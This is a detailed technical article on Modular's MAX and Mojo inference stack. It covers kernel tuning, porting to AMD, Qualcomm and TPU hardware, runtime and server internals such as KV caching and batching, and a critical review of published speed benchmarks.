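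Matrix multiplication takes far more work, mostly because of tiling. Each number in the product of two *n* × *n* matrices depends on a whole row and a whole column, which is 2*n* numbers. A chip that fetched them afresh for each of the *n*² results would read 2*n*³ numbers from memory. If it instead calculates the results in square tiles with *T* rows and *T* columns, every number it fetches contributes to *T* results, and the total falls:

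numbers read = 2*n*³ / *T*

For *n* = 4096, tiles of 256 × 256 reduce the reads from about 137 billion to 537 million. Bigger tiles would reduce them further, but the data for a tile has to fit into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. If the kernel works through the rows and columns in steps of 64, each tile needs two blocks of 256 × 64 numbers at a time, which take up 64 KiB in a 16-bit format.

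AMD's MI300 has exactly that much fast memory for each group of arithmetic units, and its successor, the MI355, has 160 KB. The newer chip can therefore hold two pairs of blocks and load one while it calculates with the other. The best tile size may differ between chips, so Modular's kernels take it as a parameter, which lets an engineer retune a kernel without changing its algorithm.

That stops working when the instructions change. AI chips have special instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers, and each design requires certain block sizes and a certain distribution of the numbers across threads. Chips also move data differently. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a unit that copies tiles in the background, and the MI355 can transpose a block while loading it. Developers have to write new code for such features. In version 26.5, for example, Modular added an attention kernel for the matrix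 hardware in Apple's M5, which cut the time to first token by a factor of about 1.4 on an input of 8,192 tokens.

Apple's GPUs also show that a backend is of little use without kernels. Modular announced early support for them in September 2025. In January 2026, MAX could compile graphs for Apple GPUs and send them to the hardware, but Modular said most of its models still did not run there because hardware-specific kernels were missing. Modular's *MAX 26.4 / Mojo 1.0.0b2* extended support to almost all compatible models in June, on the M3 and newer chips. Support for the M1 and M2 followed in August.

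Supporting different chips also takes work outside the kernels and compiler. Until version 26.5, the part of MAX that moves a model's stored attention data between machines worked only with NVIDIA GPUs. A new memory manager prevents free memory from breaking up into unusable pieces. Version 26.5 turned it on by default for NVIDIA GPUs, but users had to switch it on for AMD's MI300 series.

### What a new chip needs

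The Mojo compiler first has to generate code for the chip. If LLVM already has a backend for that chip, most of this work is done. Otherwise, the chipmaker must write one or find another way to get Mojo's intermediate code into its own compiler.

MAX then needs to control the device, which it does through an interface called `DeviceContext`. A small test program that adds two vectors uses nearly all of the interface's basic functions. The program reserves memory on the device, copies the inputs there, compiles the kernel, launches it, waits for it to finish and copies the result back. An engineer implements each of these calls with the chip's driver, so the graph compiler and the runtime can use the chip without depending on how the driver works.

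The first two steps give a chip that works but is probably slow. Tuning the kernels to make it faster comes last and takes the longest. Large models also need a library that lets several chips combine their results. AMD's MI355, Qualcomm's accelerators and Google's TPUs required very different amounts of new work.

### AMD's MI355: a new member of a known family

In late August 2025, AMD and the cloud company TensorWave asked Modular to show MAX on the MI355 at a press event on 16 September. Modular had no MI355, and its engineers first logged in to one on 1 September. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the two weeks that followed.

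Before they had access to an MI355, the engineers compiled kernels for it and checked the assembly code by eye, which doesn't require the chip. On the first day with access, they installed the ordinary MAX package and served a model without changing anything. This worked because MAX had officially supported the closely related MI300X and MI325X since Modular's *MAX v25.4* in June. Code generation and the device interface already existed, so only tuning remained.

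Sharpe and colleagues listed what they changed for each of the chip's new features:

| New in the MI355 | Change in Modular's software |
|---|---|
| Instructions that convert 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 | Number conversion in Mojo's standard library |
| Matrix instructions for larger blocks | More tile sizes to choose from |
| 160 KB of fast memory instead of 64 KB | New values for the tile-size parameters |
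| Transposing while loading | Loading code in `LayoutTensor` |
| More main memory | None, because MAX's scheduler forms larger batches by itself |

The matrix multiplication kernel had about 500 lines. On two 8192 × 8192 matrices, it initially reached 1,202 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,561 trillion for AMD's hipBLASLt library. After a day of parameter changes, it reached 1,611 trillion, 3% more than AMD's library. The engineers spent the rest of the two weeks on other matrix sizes, attention and automated benchmarks.

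Two engineers did the work in 20 small code changes. One was on holiday for part of the time, so the team counted the effort as one and a half people for two weeks, or three weeks of one engineer's time. That is impressive for a chip nobody in the company had used before. But the work was to adapt MAX to the next chip in a series, so the figure is of little use for estimating how long a chip with a different design would take.

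Sharpe and colleagues also wrote that 99.9% of the stack is independent of the hardware, without explaining how they measured it. Modular put the public repository at more than 450,000 lines of code in May 2025, and 0.1% of that is about 450 lines, fewer than the AMD matrix multiplication alone. Including the closed part of the stack would raise the total, but the library also has separate code for several generations of NVIDIA GPUs, so the figure is better read as a slogan than as a measurement.

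Engineers at Meta have tested porting to a sibling of this chip, AMD's MI350X. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) moved the training of recommendation models to it from NVIDIA's B200. Their optimisations sped up training by up to 1.5 times compared with a direct port. Some of the improvement came from revising the models to use the AMD chip's larger memory, which is 1.6 times that of the B200.

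Meta trained models with PyTorch and Triton, whereas MAX runs models that are already trained, so the 1.5 figure doesn't apply directly to MAX. Still, no compiler or kernel library would have made those changes to the models. A company that writes its model once and runs it everywhere may give up some of the speed it would get by designing the model around the chip.

### Qualcomm: a different kind of processor

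Support for "Dragonfly" can mean several things, because Qualcomm (2026) uses the name for a range of data-centre products, including CPUs and networking. The AI accelerators in the range are the AI200, AI250 and AI300. Most of the work Modular has described was on an older product, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra. This card has four chips, each with 32 GB of memory and 16 cores, and was the first non-GPU accelerator that Modular integrated into MAX.

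Code generation was the easiest part because the cores belong to Qualcomm's Hexagon family, for which LLVM already had a backend. Ordinary Mojo vector operations therefore compiled to the right instructions. Reyes and colleagues added direct access to the matrix unit and to the hardware that copies data between memories.

The device interface needed more adjustment. GPUs accept several queues of work at once, but here `DeviceContext` had to manage with one. A GPU program also divides its work into a grid of thread blocks, while this chip expects a number of cores and threads. In the team's vector addition kernel, each thread therefore works through a range of positions (with the variables renamed here):

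```mojo
var (first, last) = npu_work_range(n)
for i in range(first, last):
    c[i] = a[i] + b[i]
```

Another difference was that Mojo kernels have typed arguments, while Qualcomm's software passes a plain list of memory addresses. A compiler engineer would normally write a new compilation step to convert one form into the other. But Mojo code can examine a kernel's signature at compile time, so the team wrote the conversion in Mojo without changing the compiler.

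The kernels took much longer. The chip has no cache that automatically keeps recently used data close by, so the programmer must move each tile into the fast memory explicitly. The matrix unit also needs its data converted to a special arrangement called the crouton layout. When a language model generates text for one user, the input has a single row, and the conversion takes more time than the matrix unit saves, so the team uses the slower vector unit.

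Speculative decoding, another optimisation, affects this choice. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. With three predicted tokens, the large model's input has four rows instead of one, which is enough to make the matrix unit worthwhile. The trade-off would be different on a GPU, and a programmer can't see it in the model's definition.

The team began with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The first complete run was about 1.6 times slower than Qualcomm's existing PyTorch software. Roughly three weeks of optimisation made it 6.7 times as fast as that software, and more than ten times as fast as the first run. To reach that speed, the team wrote a variant of the model with operations fused specifically for this chip. Reyes and colleagues open their article by promising that developers won't have to rewrite any of their stack, which may be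 true if a model only has to run, regardless of speed.

The next model was Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take about 62 GB, so the team split them across the card's four chips. After each part of a layer, the chips have to add up their partial results. They do this through a new Qualcomm library, which slows the exchanges because the host computer coordinates each one. A second version of Gemma 4 uses only a few specialised parts of the model for each token. Placing those parts on different chips would have required many of these slow exchanges, so the team split every part across all four chips instead.

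Reyes and colleagues wrote in one passage that it took under six months to get from the first Gemma 4 kernel to a live service, and in others that it took under three months. They did not say how many engineers took part. They said they had spent considerable time with Qualcomm's engineers on performance problems and new features for Qualcomm's interface, help that an independent team might not get.

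When the article appeared in August 2026, the Mojo compiler worked and GPT-2 ran on the newer Dragonfly AI200, but the team was still validating and optimising the rest of the stack.

### Google TPUs: an outside team, but few details

The TPU is the most relevant case for judging whether chipmakers and their contractors can extend MAX themselves. Modular reported at its August conference that engineers at HTEC, an engineering services firm, had brought up TPU support on their own, with Modular in a supporting role. Modular said the work took "only a few months with only a few engineers".

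TPUs are hard to support, partly because they do most of their arithmetic in large grids of multipliers, and software has to plan the movement of data into them. LLVM has no public backend for TPUs, and Google distributes its low-level TPU compiler as a closed library, so HTEC could not simply follow the route that worked for Hexagon. Modular's staff had mentioned in the forum thread *Optimization for TPU (Cloud)* that several of them had worked on or with Google's TPU software, so Modular's support may have been valuable.

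Modular's short account omits how HTEC generates the machine code, which models run and how fast they are. HTEC also did the work before the October release, presumably with access to code that the public could not see. HTEC's success makes it more plausible that outsiders can write a backend, but a chipmaker cannot yet use it to estimate what the job would cost.

### The claim of ten times less effort

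Modular claimed in August that it had brought up Trainium, TPUs, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra and Dragonfly with "more than 10x reduction in engineering effort" compared with what was "traditionally required" to support new AI hardware. It did not name an earlier project as a baseline or publish the number of engineer-months for either side of the comparison.

The work required depends heavily on what counts as finished. Running GPT-2, as on the Dragonfly AI200, takes a small fraction of the work behind a mature software stack for dozens of models, and Modular still expected to need months to bring these four chips into production. The total also depends on whether it includes the work of the chipmaker's engineers and the years Modular spent on the shared software. The MI355 account has the best figures, but they are for a GPU and can't support a claim about these four chips.

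MAX very plausibly saves chipmakers some work. The Qualcomm team did not have to write a model server, a graph compiler or a definition of Gemma 4, all of which a company starting from nothing would need. But most chipmakers can connect their chips to PyTorch or XLA instead of starting from nothing. A useful test would compare how long two teams take to bring the same models to the same speed on one chip, one team using MAX and the other an established framework.

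### Supported chips and published backends

The October release contains the backends for CPUs and for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple GPUs. In its summary of version 26.7, Modular offered these as reference points for anyone who wants to bring MAX to a new accelerator. The company planned to publish its plugins for other chips, including Dragonfly and the TPU, "in the coming months". The support that Modular announced in August and the source it released in October therefore cover different sets of hardware:

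| Hardware | State of support | Backend source in the October release |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | Established | Yes |
| NVIDIA GPUs | In production, from small Jetson modules to data-centre chips such as the B200 | Yes |
| AMD GPUs | In production, including the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X | Yes |
| Apple silicon GPUs | M1 and newer, with almost all compatible models on the M3 and newer | Yes |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Gemma 4 running as a live service in August 2026 | No |
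| Qualcomm Dragonfly AI200 | GPT-2 running in August 2026 | No, but planned |
| Google TPUs | Announced in August 2026, without a list of models | No, but planned |
| Amazon Trainium | Announced in August 2026, without a list of models | No |

Modular did not name Trainium or the Cloud AI 100 in its plan, although "other chips" may well include them. According to ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026), Modular also presented a wider ambition at the August conference, for the same software to run on desktop machines with Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors as well.

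The published code is a good starting point for a company designing another GPU, since it has three GPU backends to compare. A company whose chip resembles Qualcomm's, with explicitly managed memory and no thread blocks, has no close example yet and has to rely on the description by Reyes and colleagues. They announced a more general version of `DeviceContext`, meant to let hardware companies do this work themselves. A team that starts now may have to adapt its driver code when that version arrives.

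## The runtime and the model server

The runtime has to supply the weights, memory on the chip and the user's input before the compiled model in the MEF file can produce any output.

### Loading and executing the compiled file

A Python program uses the runtime through an `InferenceSession` object, which has a list of devices that always includes the host CPU. Modular's *InferenceSession* describes loading a model in two steps. `compile` produces the compiled model without using weights or device memory, so it works on a machine that lacks the target chip. `init` then attaches the weights, which the program passes as a table of names and values.

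Operators can use this division to avoid compiling on every new server. One session saves its compiled graphs in a directory, and sessions on other machines load them from there. If a graph is missing, the session reports an error instead of compiling it. MAX identifies saved graphs by name and signature. If a developer changes a layer without changing either, the servers may load the old version, so the developer should export the model again.

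In Boulala's example, the compiled program's `init` part passes the weights and a device handle to the `execute` part. For models spread over several GPUs, the compiled graph can also split the weights and send each piece to its GPU. Modular introduced this splitting in version 26.5 for its newer model-building classes, and it saved about 10 GiB per GPU on one DeepSeek-V3 configuration. According to Modular's *Model*, a program can replace a loaded model's weights without recompiling the model. This is useful when training continues elsewhere and regularly produces new weights.

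When the program calls `execute`, the runtime's memory manager allocates memory for the intermediate tensors based on the sizes of the inputs. A 2 GB tensor can't fit in ten separate 1 GB gaps, so the defragmenting memory manager in version 26.5 uses virtual addresses, which let a program use separate pieces of physical memory as one continuous block.

The runtime then starts the kernels. It gives each generated entry point a list of inputs and outputs and a pointer to the runtime's data. Once an output is ready, the dependencies in the MEF file determine which kernels need it. Boulala did not explain how the runtime chooses between kernels that are ready at the same time, and Modular's reference pages for `InferenceSession` and `Model` do not cover it either.

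### Launching kernels and waiting for results

A CPU normally queues GPU kernel launches and continues with other work while the GPU processes them. It has to synchronise, or wait for the GPU, only when it needs a result, such as the next token to send to a user. Errors can therefore appear some time after their cause. According to MAX's C header file, reproduced in Docs.rs' *max-sys 0.1.1*, most errors during model initialisation surface only at the next synchronisation point.

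A program that uses several queues on one GPU must make sure that one queue doesn't read data before another has written it. MAX used to synchronise automatically when a program copied a buffer between queues. In the development build from late October 2026, Modular removed this automatic wait and required developers to supply an event, a marker in one queue that another can wait for. Mojo developers must also keep the buffers alive until the queues have synchronised.

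Each kernel launch takes CPU time. Suppose a language model has 32 layers with ten kernels each and a launch takes 5 microseconds. The CPU then spends 1.6 milliseconds launching the 320 kernels for one token. If the model has 16 GB of weights, an H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds just to read them, so the CPU stays ahead. But if four GPUs share the weights, each reads its part in 1.2 milliseconds and may have to wait for the CPU, because every GPU still needs its own launches.

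MAX can reduce this overhead by recording a sequence of launches and replaying it. Modular calls the recording a **device graph**, and NVIDIA calls its version a CUDA graph. The model's developer calls `capture` with sample inputs and a number that identifies the recording, then calls `replay` with the same number for later passes. *Use CUDA graphs*, a guide to another inference engine, mistral.rs, explains that the technique doesn't change the model's calculations.

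A recording works only for inputs with the same shapes and number formats as those used during capture, so MAX's server makes separate recordings for different batch sizes. Capture can fail if the model makes the CPU wait for the GPU partway through. When the server uses device graphs on AMD GPUs, it compiles the model without the fallback to AMD's matrix multiplication library, so it relies more on Modular's kernels. The function `debug_verify_replay` runs the model normally and checks that it launches the same kernels as the recording.

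The server turns device graphs on automatically for some models, including several versions of OLMo and Qwen. On Apple GPUs, MAX reduces the overhead in another way, by submitting several consecutive launches together.

The CPU also has to choose the next requests and prepare their inputs. MAX's overlap scheduler does this while the GPU works on the current batch. Most models now use it by default, although Modular's *max serve* still calls it "an experimental feature which may crash and burn".

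### How the server forms batches

The model server normally has an API server, which receives requests, and a separate model worker, which groups them into batches and runs the model. Each request has two phases. In **prefill**, the model processes the prompt, and in **decoding**, it then generates the response token by token. Prefill gives the chip a lot of arithmetic to do at once, but decoding for one user does very little arithmetic for each weight read from memory, so decoding benefits more from batching.

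A long prompt can delay responses to other requests. To limit this delay, the server can use chunked prefill, which divides the prompt into pieces that fit a limit on input tokens per batch. At a limit of 4,096, a prompt of 8,200 tokens becomes two full chunks and a remainder of eight tokens, which still needs a complete pass through the model. Operators can prevent such small remainders by setting a minimum chunk size. With a minimum of 256, the server shortens the second chunk to 3,848 tokens and leaves 256 for the third.

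The server can also mix the two phases in one batch, so that it keeps generating answers already in progress while it processes new prompts. Another option makes the server wait a few milliseconds before it starts a prefill batch so that more requests can join, but the first request then waits longer for its answer.

By default, the queue in front of the worker has no length limit. If requests arrive faster than the GPU can process them, users wait longer and longer, which can look like a stall even though the model is working normally. Since version 26.5, operators can set a maximum queue length, and the server rejects new requests with HTTP error 429 when the queue is full.

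### The key-value cache

In each attention layer, a language model calculates a key and a value for every token. To process a new token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the result to combine their values. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the server keeps them in a **key-value cache** (KV cache) instead of recalculating them for every new token.

The memory needed for one token is:

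bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor 2 covers the key and the value. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. In a 16-bit format, this gives:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore takes 1 GiB. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, a single conversation takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the weights.

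The operator sets the fraction of the GPU's memory that the process may use. MAX's server subtracts the weights, the peak use it measured during warm-up, the device graphs and a fixed safety margin, and gives the rest to the cache. On an 80 GB GPU with the fraction set to 0.9, the process may use 72 GB. The weights take 16 GB. If the other items take 4 GB, the cache gets 52 GB, enough for about 397,000 tokens or 48 conversations of 8,192 tokens.

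The final length of a conversation is unpredictable. If the server reserved space for the maximum length each time, only three conversations would fit into those 52 GB. A **paged cache** divides the memory into blocks of equal size and assigns more blocks to a conversation as it grows. With blocks of 128 tokens, for example, each block would take 16 MiB in this model, and a conversation would leave at most part of its last block unused.

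Storing the cache in a smaller number format makes room for more tokens. In version 26.5, Modular added a cache that stores 8-bit integers with shared scaling factors. Modular reported that it uses half the memory of a 16-bit cache, with nearly the same speed and accuracy. In the example, this would roughly double the number of conversations to 96.

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. With **prefix caching**, the server finds the matching blocks from an earlier request and skips that part of prefill. If the instructions have 2,000 tokens and the user's question has 100, the model processes only a little over 100 tokens.

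MAX recognises matching blocks by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from their content. The default is a fast 64-bit hash, but operators can choose SHA-256, which makes it practically impossible for different texts to get the same fingerprint. A request can also include a "salt" that limits which other requests may reuse its blocks. Without a salt, a customer on a shared server could infer from an unusually fast response that someone else had recently sent the same text.

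The server can keep additional blocks in the host computer's memory or on disk, which are slower than GPU memory but much larger. Before version 26.5, a host cache size of 50 GB gave each copy of a model its own 50 GB, but now all the copies share one cache of that size. Operators who run several copies should check this setting when they upgrade.

### Dividing a model across devices

In **data parallelism**, each GPU or group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and handles different requests. In **tensor parallelism**, the GPUs split each layer and combine their partial results, as the four chips on Qualcomm's card do for Gemma 4.

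Dividing a model across GPUs leaves more room for the cache than putting a full copy on each one. Under the assumptions above, four 80 GB GPUs with separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B could store about 1.59 million tokens. If they divide the model instead, each GPU holds only 4 GB of weights and two of the eight key-value heads. Each GPU then has 64 GB for the cache and uses 32 KiB of it per token, so together they can store about 1.95 million tokens. However, the GPUs have to exchange data in every layer.

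With data parallelism, one copy of the model may have much more prefill work than another. MAX has an optional balancer that measures this imbalance by dividing the average number of tokens per copy by the highest number on any copy. If two copies have 4,000 and 1,000 tokens, the result is 2,500 ÷ 4,000, or 0.625, which is below the default threshold of 0.8. The balancer may then shorten the larger chunk and postpone the rest. Copies can reuse each other's cached prefixes by copying blocks directly between GPUs.

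**Expert parallelism** places a model's experts, specialised parts like those in the second version of Gemma 4, on different GPUs. A heavily used expert can overload its GPU, so MAX can use statistics from earlier requests to move experts or copy the most used ones. The GPUs also have to exchange data at fixed points. If one has no requests and skips its pass, the others may wait for it indefinitely, so the server has an option to run the model even on an empty batch.

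### Tracing a stall or a memory failure

Before October 2026, Modular had opened the server, the Python classes `InferenceSession` and `Model`, and the Python profiling module. The October release added the source of the runtime beneath them.

If a model stops producing tokens, the server's watchdog can shut down the decoding worker after a set time without activity, so that the hosting system can restart it. The watchdog is off by default, and a restart restores the service without revealing the cause. To find the cause, a developer can first make the server synchronise after every pass, so that errors appear closer to their source, and then turn off device graphs. If turning them off ends the stall, `debug_verify_replay` can show whether the recording differs from normal execution. NVIDIA's Nsight profiler can show which kernels ran and which part of the program launched them.

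Developers could do all of this without the runtime's source. Some stalls come from the kernels, which were also already public. In version 26.5, Modular fixed an attention kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs that hung when a row had no valid positions. But if the fault was in the runtime, a developer could trace it only as far as a call such as `execute` or `replay`. Now the developer can follow the call into the runtime, add logging and test a repair. On NVIDIA GPUs, the developer still can't trace a fault into NVIDIA's driver, which is closed.

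Memory can run out for several reasons. If the process uses too much, the operator can lower its memory fraction, which leaves less room for the cache. If a program records its own device graphs, each recording keeps some working memory until the program releases it. Even after that, the runtime can't recover the output buffers while Python variables still refer to them.

Fragmentation was harder to diagnose without the source code. Before version 26.5, an environment variable was supposed to turn on the defragmenting memory manager, but Modular later found that it had no effect. A user who set it and still ran out of memory could easily have concluded that fragmentation was not the problem. With the runtime's source, a developer can check whether such a setting reaches the memory manager.

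## What has been measured about speed and portability

Published speed results for Modular's software come from three kinds of test. Kernel tests time one routine on one chip. Server tests send requests to a whole model server, so they also cover the graph compiler, the runtime and how the server batches requests. Production figures come from live services, where the operator's choice of chip, number format and spare capacity matters as much as the software. A good result in one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result in another, since a slow server can lose the time a fast kernel saves.

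### Throughput, time to first token and latency

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip or server handles for all its users together, and it largely determines the cost. Time to first token is the wait before the answer starts. People use "latency" for that wait or for the time until the whole answer has arrived. For an answer of *n* tokens, the whole time is:

total time = time to first token + *n* / output speed

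Output speed here means the tokens per second that one user receives. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial AI services, compared providers of Google's Gemma 4 31B using prompts of 10,000 tokens. SambaNova had a higher output speed than FriendliAI, at 206 tokens per second against 140, but took 3.00 seconds to start answering, against 0.77 for FriendliAI. For a 500-token answer, FriendliAI finished first, in 4.33 seconds against 5.43. SambaNova would finish first only on answers longer than about 970 tokens.

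Larger batches raise total throughput but slow down each user. *SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open source model server, warns that single figures can therefore mislead. It recommends a curve showing the best throughput at each speed per user, whereas Modular has mostly published single figures.

### Kernel tests at Oak Ridge

The most detailed outside test is *Mojo* (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025), an academic study of the Mojo language mostly by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They wrote four scientific workloads in Mojo, ran the same code on NVIDIA's H100 and AMD's MI300A GPUs, and compared it with versions in CUDA and HIP, the chipmakers' own GPU programming systems. They ran each test at least 100 times and did not tune the Mojo code for either chip.

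In the table, 1.00 means that Mojo was as fast as the vendor's version, and 0.50 would mean half as fast.

| Workload | What it calculates | H100, against CUDA | MI300A, against HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil | New values for a 3D grid from neighbouring cells, as in heat flow | 0.82 to 0.87 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream, simple operations | Copies, multiples and sums of long arrays | 1.01 to 1.02 | 1.00 |
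| BabelStream, dot product | Two arrays multiplied together and added up | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| miniBUDE | How strongly two molecules bind, for drug discovery | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Hartree–Fock, 64 to 256 atoms | An approximate quantum state of helium atoms | 2.33 to 2.52 | 0.007 to 0.008 |
| Hartree–Fock, 1,024 atoms | The same, with more functions per atom | About 0.02 | No result |

Mojo did well on the stencil and BabelStream, where the chip spends most of its time moving data. The stencil was slower on the H100 partly because the Mojo compiler used more registers, the small storage locations beside the arithmetic units. In the dot product, the CUDA version used a block size suited to the particular NVIDIA chip, while the Mojo version had to run on both vendors' chips.

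miniBUDE depends on arithmetic, and Mojo lacked a "fast-math" option, which lets a compiler trade a little accuracy for speed. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the AMD chip Mojo was also slower than HIP with fast-math turned off.

Hartree–Fock gave the strangest results. It relies on atomic operations, which stop threads from overwriting each other's updates to a shared number. With 256 atoms, Mojo took 187 milliseconds on the H100 and CUDA took 472. On the MI300A, the same Mojo code took 25.3 seconds, 142 times as long as HIP's 0.178. Mojo was also 56 times slower than CUDA with 1,024 atoms. Godoy and colleagues suspected an unusual weakness in the language but did not find the cause.

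Godoy and colleagues reported an average efficiency score of 0.92 for Hartree–Fock, the same as for the stencil, because large wins on one chip cancelled out severe losses on the other. They warned about this effect. The average is poor evidence of portability because it hides the difference between the chips, which is the study's most important result.

These results come from a development build dated 25 June 2025, when AMD support was new and more than a year before Modular released Mojo 1.0 in August 2026. The workloads contain no attention or large matrix multiplication and don't use MAX's graph compiler, so the results are better evidence about what a scientist can expect from a new Mojo kernel than about how fast MAX runs a chatbot.

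Later academic work has added little on this question. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on financial computing with the same short title, puts Mojo's performance within 10 to 20% of hand-tuned C++ or CUDA. But its performance data are calibrated from earlier benchmarks, including Modular's own, so they can't independently confirm those results.

### Whole-server comparisons

Modular's clearest recent server result is for Gemma 4. Modular's *Day Zero Launch* (2026), published on 2 April, reported 15% higher throughput than vLLM on NVIDIA's B200. It named the vLLM version, a development build of 0.18.2, but did not give the number format, prompt and answer lengths, number of simultaneous users, or time to first token. The headline promised the "fastest performance" on AMD too, but the article has no speed figure for an AMD chip.

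It does have accuracy scores, which matter because a server can gain speed by calculating less precisely:

| Test | MAX on B200 | vLLM on B200 | MAX on AMD MI355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 84.72% | Not measured | 84.94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.94% | 94.69% | 94.37% |
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 84.69% | 84.38% | 84.38% |

The GSM8K and ChartQA scores all fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 320, so Modular probably used samples of that size. If so, MAX's lead over vLLM on the B200 is four questions in mathematics and one on charts, which could easily be due to chance. The scores make a serious fault in either version of MAX unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss of a point or two in accuracy.

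In slides for the MLSys 2026 conference, Modular also compared MAX with vLLM on Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, again on the B200. For image generation, it reported that FLUX.1 ran up to 3.3 times faster with MAX than with Diffusers, a PyTorch library. That figure is the best case, and Diffusers is a weaker baseline than vLLM because it is built more for convenience than for serving speed.

The slides also report results from a customer, Hippocratic AI, which makes software that talks to patients. After it switched to MAX, its first tokens arrived in under 500 milliseconds. Average end-to-end latency fell by 22%, and the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, fell by 30%. These are the right measures for spoken conversation. Modular described the earlier software only as "existing solutions", though, so the results can't be used to compare MAX with a particular rival.

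In a speed comparison, the version of the baseline software can matter more than the reported difference between the products. *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs public inference benchmarks, reports that vLLM's throughput for Kimi K2.5 on AMD's MI355X rose 7.7-fold in 25 days in March 2026. The gain came from a newer vLLM, faster kernels from AMD and a better division of the model across chips. An unchanged rival that was three times as fast as vLLM at the start of that period would have been less than half as fast by the end.

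vLLM is also not the chipmaker's own software. After the March improvements, it peaked at 2,687 tokens per second per GPU. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* reports 5,369.6 for the same family of models with ATOM, AMD's own inference engine. The two tests may differ in workload and settings, but a factor of two leaves plenty of room for a server to beat vLLM and still lose to AMD.

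Outside comparisons of MAX with vLLM are rare. *Modular MAX vs vLLM Performance Comparison on Vast.ai* (Team Vast, 2025), from a GPU rental service, reports identical tests of both with Llama 3.1 8B in July 2025. Both servers have changed too much since then for those tests to show which is faster now.

### Production figures

Modular's largest named customer is the Chinese AI company MiniMax. According to Modular, MiniMax runs its M3 model on a dedicated Modular deployment that handles "billions of tokens per minute". Modular wrote kernels for M3's sparse attention, which processes only selected parts of a long text, and tuned the deployment to MiniMax's traffic. In a statement that Modular published, MiniMax's co-founder Yeyi praised the performance and cost per token but gave no figures for either.

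Processing billions of tokens per minute is good evidence that MAX can run reliably at a large scale, but it doesn't measure efficiency. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on H100* gives 1,141 tokens per second per GPU for vLLM when each user receives 50 tokens per second. At that rate, vLLM would need about 14,600 H100s to reach a billion tokens per minute (16.7 million per second). Modular did not publish how many chips MiniMax uses, which kind they are, or whether the total includes input tokens read from cache.

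OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model providers, is the other production case. Modular served OpenRouter's traffic for several months under the name ModelRun and said its own endpoints had "consistently ranked at or near the top" for latency and throughput. It published no numbers with this claim and did not name the models.

Modular also cites Artificial Analysis, which does publish numbers. Artificial Analysis' *Modular*, an overview of Modular's cloud service, had these results in early November 2026:

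| Model on Modular Cloud | Number format | Output speed, tokens per second | Time to first token | Time to a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | NVFP4 | 217 | 0.37 s | 2.68 s |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | NVFP4 | 228 | 0.43 s | 10.22 s |
| Qwen3.8 27B, without reasoning | NVFP4 | 196 | 0.61 s | 3.16 s |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | NVFP4 | 159 | 0.60 s | 16.37 s |
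| GLM-5.3 | Not given | 187 | 0.63 s | 13.96 s |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | Not given | 206 | 0.89 s | 13.02 s |
| MiniMax-M3 | Not given | 179 | 1.11 s | 15.08 s |

Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer, so the last column is more useful to a waiting user than the time to first token.

Modular ran Gemma 4 without reasoning at 277 tokens per second, compared with 206 for SambaNova and 8 for the slowest provider. With reasoning, Artificial Analysis measured 296 tokens per second for Modular and 488 for SambaNova, which uses chips of its own design. Modular still began its answer slightly sooner, after 6.29 seconds compared with 6.82 for SambaNova.

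How much of this comes from MAX is unclear. NVFP4 is a 4-bit format, so the chip reads little more than a quarter as much weight data per token as it would at 16 bits, which puts a rival serving the model in 16 bits at a large disadvantage. Modular charged $0.17 per million tokens for Gemma 4, compared with $0.11 at DigitalOcean and Parasail. Cheaper providers may put more users on each chip and accept lower speeds. Modular's result for Gemma 4 without reasoning also varied, from 217 in one snapshot to 277 in another, a bigger difference than its 15% lead over vLLM.

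Small number formats can also reduce accuracy. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested 103 endpoints on tool use, scientific reasoning and long texts, and found 24 statistically worse than its own copies of the same models. The index covers six models but not Gemma 4, so it can't show whether Modular's fast 4-bit version of that model gives worse answers.

Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed nine providers in early December, and Modular was no longer one of them. A typical benchmark task took about 17 minutes on MiniMax's own service and 6.9 minutes on CoreWeave's. MiniMax may handle outside requests on machines that aren't part of its Modular deployment, so these times don't measure MAX's speed. But they are a reason not to assume that Modular's flagship customer offers the fastest service.

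### From single results to every chip

To show that one stack can match vendor software on every chip, Modular would need a comparison with the vendor's best software on each of them, using the same model, number format and load. The published results are much patchier:

| Chip | Best available result | Baseline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 15% more throughput on Gemma 4 | vLLM | No comparison with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM |
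| AMD MI355 | One matrix multiplication 3% faster | AMD's hipBLASLt | No whole model against AMD's ATOM |
| Apple M5 | First token 1.4 times sooner on a long input | MAX without the new kernel | No comparison with Apple's software |
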